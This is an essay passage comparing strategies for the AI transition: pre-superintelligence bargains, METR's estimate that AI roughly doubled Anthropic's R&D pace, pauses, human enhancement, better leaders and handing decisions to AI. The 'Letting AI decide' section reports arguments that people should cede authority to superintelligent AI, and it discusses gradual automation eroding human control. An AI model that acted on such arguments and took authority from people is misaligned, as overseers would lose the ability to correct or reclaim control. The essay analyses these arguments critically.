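Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise, before either has superintelligence, to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose each side values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that the first tenth is worth far more than the last. With no deal and an even chance of winning everything, each side's prospects are worth

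0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5

If they agree that the winner will take 80% and the loser 20%, each side's prospects improve to

0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

Both should sign. But a side that is more than about 81% sure of winning does better without the deal, so the chance to agree on one could disappear well before the race ends. Once one side has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth 0.89. An honest adviser that served only the winner's interests would have to tell it that keeping everything is better, so better advice would make sharing less likely. The early deal must also be binding, or the winner will break it.

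People can sometimes postpone a problem until AI can help with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would give humanity time to think with the help of better AI. But reaching that agreement would already require some civilizational competence.

### How fast AI is moving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has now published some direct evidence on the capabilities loop. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

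The main measurement is an index that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its former speed (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

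Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. The estimate also concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on these may be weak evidence of whether AI is getting better at advising a minister. If AI is improving fastest where answers are easy to check, that is another reason to expect the useful advice to arrive after the disruption.

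Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But one measured doubling doesn't show that another will follow. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

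The episode also tests risk evaluation. METR did the work with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, so a small group can produce this kind of knowledge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR did not publish this until 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic was progressing at twice the old pace, it would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in between.

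### Nineteen rounds

The toy model roughly shows how a deadline affects bootstrapping. In the version where uptake is the cube of competence and a society loses a tenth of its competence each round, the threshold is about 0.41 when *g*, the gain from advice, is 1. Suppose a society must get past a competence of 0.8 to handle the AI transition safely. The table shows how many rounds this takes.

| Starting competence | Rounds to pass 0.8 with *g* = 1 | Rounds to pass 0.8 with *g* = 2 |
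|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 32 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 13 | 3 |

A society that starts at 0.45 is safely above the threshold and would be fine without a deadline. But gains and losses almost cancel out near the threshold, so the first round raises it by only 0.005, and after ten rounds it has reached 0.55. Most of the improvement comes in the last few rounds, which are too late for a society with a deadline at round ten.

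Doubling the value of advice increases that first gain elevenfold, from 0.005 to 0.055. This is the strongest argument for optimism about fast AI progress. Suppose a round is a year, and AI will become dangerous in ten years at the old pace or in five at twice the pace. With *g* = 1, the society fails either way. If faster progress also doubles *g*, the society needs only four of its five years and succeeds. But if faster progress doubles both *g* and the rate at which problems wear competence down, the society needs ten years and fails because it has only five.

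How long a round takes depends on who has to learn. Chen's agents made roughly 150 scored attempts on each failure in at most two days. A government that learns mainly from its annual budget gets five rounds in five years. Most of the weak states that researchers have rated weren't improving at all.

Governments could try to learn faster, but only up to a point. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on approving a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. A government can shorten a notice period, and AI can prepare the papers overnight, but thinking is harder to speed up. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if the Americans had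 had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

The model also shows why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt care so much about timing. Suppose the society that starts at 0.45 must pass 0.8 by round ten, and has *g* = 1 until a better adviser doubles it. If the adviser arrives after ten rounds, competence passes 0.8 in round 13, which is too late, but if the adviser arrives after five, it does so in round nine.

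## Do the alternatives escape the same objection?

A society that needs nineteen rounds to become competent enough, and has only ten, could look for more time instead of a better adviser. Many people who doubt that AI advice will be enough prefer to buy time, by pausing AI development or making people wiser before anyone builds more powerful systems. But the same governments that might ignore a good adviser would have to run the pause. If the circularity objection counts against relying on AI help, it may count just as much against the alternatives its supporters prefer.

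We can compare the plans fairly by asking how wisely people must ask, judge and act before each one starts to help. A plan escapes the objection if people need less competence to start it than to use an AI adviser well.

### Dickens's four approaches

Dickens thinks ordinary research won't solve the post-alignment problems in time. In *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, he compares them with philosophical questions on which people have made very little progress in 300 years, and he doesn't expect much more in the next ten. Most research also addresses only one of the problems, but getting any of them wrong could be catastrophic. So he considers four approaches that might improve the chance of solving them all.

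One alternative is to study which lines of research would help with every problem at once. Dickens counts his own essay as work of this kind, but thinks the value of such work falls quickly because people eventually have to choose a strategy and follow it.

Another is to build AI assistants about as capable as people, put them to work on the problems, and hold off building superintelligence until the philosophy is better understood. Of the four, this is the closest to the plan that the circularity objection is aimed at, and it also requires a pause, which would have to begin before AI systems start rapidly improving themselves. Carlsmith's sweet spot would be a natural time for it. A society following this plan would have to be good at both using advice and stopping. Without the pause, people would have to solve everything after AI greatly raises productivity but before it controls the future.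 Dickens thinks that would work only if the problems are much easier than they look. He also expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so time may run out before the philosophy is done.

Developers could also try to steer a superintelligence towards solving the problems itself, for example by making it good at philosophy. Dickens doubts that anyone knows how to train for this, because nobody can reliably score the results. He says experts can tell that Kant's philosophy is better than an undergraduate's, but perhaps not whether it is better than Hume's, and these problems call for better philosophy than either produced. AI companies would also have to adopt the method, which they might not do if it meant training their systems very differently.

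Dickens prefers to pause frontier AI development until people know how to solve the problems. He doubts that a pause is achievable or would help, but he doubts the other approaches even more. His doubt that a pause would help is the circularity objection applied to his own plan. Most people don't care much about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so they could spend the extra years ignoring both. He concedes that an aligned superintelligence might do better than humans would, even if nobody directed it to work on such problems.

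### Is a pause one simple decision?

To agree on a worldwide pause, governments would have to take seriously a disaster that hasn't happened, give up a lot of money, and trust their rivals to do the same. Those abilities are a large part of civilizational competence. One researcher who commented on Dickens's essay wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about, so worked on inequality and the concentration of power instead.

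Supporters of a pause can reply that it takes one simple decision, while using AI well takes many subtle ones. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders told Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In a Senate speech in December, he acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Someone who reasons this way doesn't have to work out which expert is right. The minister could likewise keep her officers for another year without settling the dispute between her two advisers.

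Some invented numbers show why this might matter. Suppose that getting through the AI transition with AI advice takes ten subtle decisions, and that leaders have an 80% chance of getting each one right. If a single mistake is fatal, their chance of success is about 11%. A pause with only a 20% chance of adoption would be the better bet, provided it solved the problem. But if the pause has to last fifteen years and has a 5% chance of collapsing in each, its chance of lasting is 46%, and the overall chance of success falls to 9%. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, the overall chance is 17%.

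So the case for a pause depends heavily on how durable the pause is. A law tends to stay in place because repealing it takes a majority. But the example understates the case for AI advice, since leaders can correct many of their mistakes and may get better with practice.

Most Americans seem to have made the simple judgment already. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said too slowly. Giella reports that voters also passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres in November, though those votes may have had little to do with superintelligence. In a survey cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), 77% of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs.

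The bill has made much less progress, and hasn't moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. This suggests that a simple and popular idea can still fail when politicians have to act on it. The evidence is weak, though, because the bill has had only three months in a Congress controlled by the president's party, and people who think AI is moving too fast may not want a ban. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Bernie Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January.

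The decision also became less simple when it was drafted as a bill. In their summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill, as its sponsors describe it, covers models already in use.

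The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but he opposes the Sanders-Casar bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI, and he thinks it might attract some Republicans.

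Ending a pause will probably take more judgment than starting one. Under the bill, advanced development could resume once a new federal agency had written its rules, and officials would then have to decide which systems were safe enough to approve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, warned in its 2024 strategy update that regulators may find it hard to tell when going ahead is safe. A permanent ban would remove the need for that judgment, but MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

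MIRI also proposed a smaller first step, which it called an "off switch". Governments would set up the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or to stop the whole field, without yet agreeing to use them. That takes much less agreement than a pause. The AI companies' pacing proposals could also help prepare for a halt, since auditors who can check a slowdown could probably check a halt too.

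The effect of extra time depends on whether a society is improving or declining. In the toy model, a society that starts at 0.45 is improving, and nine extra rounds are enough to save it. One that starts at 0.40 is declining, so extra time alone makes it worse. But a pause might also slow the rate at which new problems reduce competence. If it halved that rate, the threshold for improvement would fall from 0.41 to 0.26, the same drop as from doubling the value of the advice, and the society at 0.40 would start to improve. A pause that stopped new models but left existing ones in use could slow that rate without removing the adviser.

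### Smarter people and better leaders

People could also try to become more competent without relying on AI. According to MIRI's update, in early 2024 MIRI's Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both thought people shouldn't try to align AI at their present level of cognitive ability. They favoured the drastic step of enhancing human intelligence first, for example by uploading (running an emulation of a human brain on a computer), and then leaving alignment to the smarter people. A comment under the update on LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky as saying that civilization as it stands wouldn't get to alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. If he is right, a pause by itself wouldn't be enough.

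Another commenter was more hopeful that unenhanced people might solve alignment within ten years. The commenter argued that perhaps only ten to twenty people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein's theory made it unnecessary, so a field can look stuck shortly before a breakthrough.

Enhancement would make the judging stage easier. According to MIRI's update, enhancement carries far lower risks than building superhuman AI and has much clearer signs of success. A government that can't tell whether an AI system is safe could still test people before and after a treatment to see whether they solve harder problems afterward.

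But smarter people aren't necessarily wiser. MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, an assumption Yudkowsky later decided was completely wrong. Enhanced people would at least start with human values, though some would have selfish ones. They would also have to persuade everybody else, and ministers could ignore their advice as they already ignore impartial experts. If enhanced people governed instead, somebody would have had to choose whom to enhance.

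Enhancement would probably take much longer than AI companies are willing to wait, so it seems to need a pause first. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether working on uploading might be better than promoting cooperation to buy time, but MIRI put its effort into stopping AI. By December 2024, it had shifted its focus to informing policymakers and the public, because it thought catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's posts from autumn 2026 are mostly about policy, including China's willingness to negotiate. If its leaders still favour enhancement, they seem to plan on it only after a halt.

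Putting more competent people in charge, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, needs no new technology. It also has an advantage over improving advice, because a better leader could raise all three parts of uptake (asking, believing and acting) at once. If each rises from 0.4 to 0.8, uptake rises eightfold, from 0.064 to 0.512. Voters make this choice only once every few years, and they can judge a politician's record without understanding AI.

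Voters would still need a competent candidate and some way of recognising one. In Labow's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% said neither party could do a good job. People also vote on taxes, immigration and other issues, so a candidate's competence at handling AI may have little effect on their choice. Appointments are a more promising place to start. The minister could hire a deputy who has already run a large changeover, and would have to judge only one person. But even an excellent leader can't remove the danger of acting alone if rival countries keep racing.

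Institutions could also pay for more human thought. A commenter on an earlier version of Dickens's essay, *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, pointed out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and other scholars to work on these problems. None had done so. They didn't need anyone else's agreement, so this looks like a failure to ask for advice. Better human advice depends on institutions asking for it, just as AI advice does.

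### Letting AI decide

If leaders are too unreliable to act on good advice, AI systems could make the decisions instead. A system that ran the minister's department could detect the danger in year fifteen and keep the officers without convincing anyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defended this handover, which would almost eliminate the problem of uptake for every decision the system controlled.

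People would still have to choose what to hand over, to which system, and how they could take it back. This is probably the hardest judgment, because it concerns the questions on which an adviser can't build a track record. A mistake may also be permanent, whereas the adviser chosen by Machiavelli's foolish prince would eventually die. If the minister gets bad advice, she can ignore the next piece, but if a bad system runs her department for long enough, nobody else will know how to do the work.

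People must also choose whose values the system will follow. An intent-aligned system that answers to the minister may still put the election first, because that is what she wants. A system that answers to nobody would need good values of its own, which intent alignment doesn't supply. So handing over government requires a different kind of AI from the one whose advice people were failing to use.

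AI leaders argued about this publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will end up giving superintelligent systems authority, and often should, as long as they do it safely. As Mills describes the argument, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers once statistics show they are safer.

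Mills also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had advocated human control in many public remarks, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

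Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question with old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accepted that there may need to be limits on how autonomously AI is used to build the next AI.

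The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks on the topic, though Castro says he pointed to essays and interviews in which he supported democratic oversight. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

Leaders of other companies spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and he too called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In its 30 November essay, OpenAI presented keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. A few days earlier, Amodei had complained that some rivals repeated slogans about human control without substantially changing what they were building.

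Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry expects AI to take over institutions without necessarily wanting it to. In an October lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026), he said people share this view because it seems inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a similar account from an employee of a large AI lab. He said he didn't prefer permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but he could see no other option after superintelligence, and it was much better than everyone dying.

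Amodei and Altman agree, at least in public, that AI shouldn't govern. It is harder to say where completing a task ends and governing begins. Assessing one benefit claim is a task, but assessing every claim for fifteen years, when no official can check the results or take back the work, is much closer to governing. The minister could reach that point without deciding to hand over power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Keeping control therefore takes competence too, because somebody has to notice when a series of sensible automations is handing over power.

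### How the plans compare

The table gives a rough judgment of what each plan requires at each stage, with reliance on AI advice included for comparison.

| Plan | Asking | Judging | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on AI advice | Raise each important problem, or let an adviser raise it | Choose between advisers, often without a track record | Carry out many different recommendations |
| Pause AI now | Ask one question that much of the public already asks | Little to begin, but a lot to decide when to resume | Get rivals to join and keep the pause going for years |
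| Build human-level AI, then pause | Direct the assistants to the neglected problems | Assess their answers and recognise when to stop | Carry out their advice and stop just as AI becomes most useful |
| Enhance human intelligence | Decide to fund the research | Test whether people think better, which is fairly easy, and whether they are wiser, which isn't | Hold back AI for long enough, then listen to the enhanced people |
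| Choose better leaders | Treat competence with AI as an important quality | Assess people and their records instead of technical plans | Elect or appoint them, though they can't control rival countries |
| Let AI decide | Very little after the handover | Choose the system, its powers and its values, perhaps permanently | Very little after the handover, unless people want to take control back |
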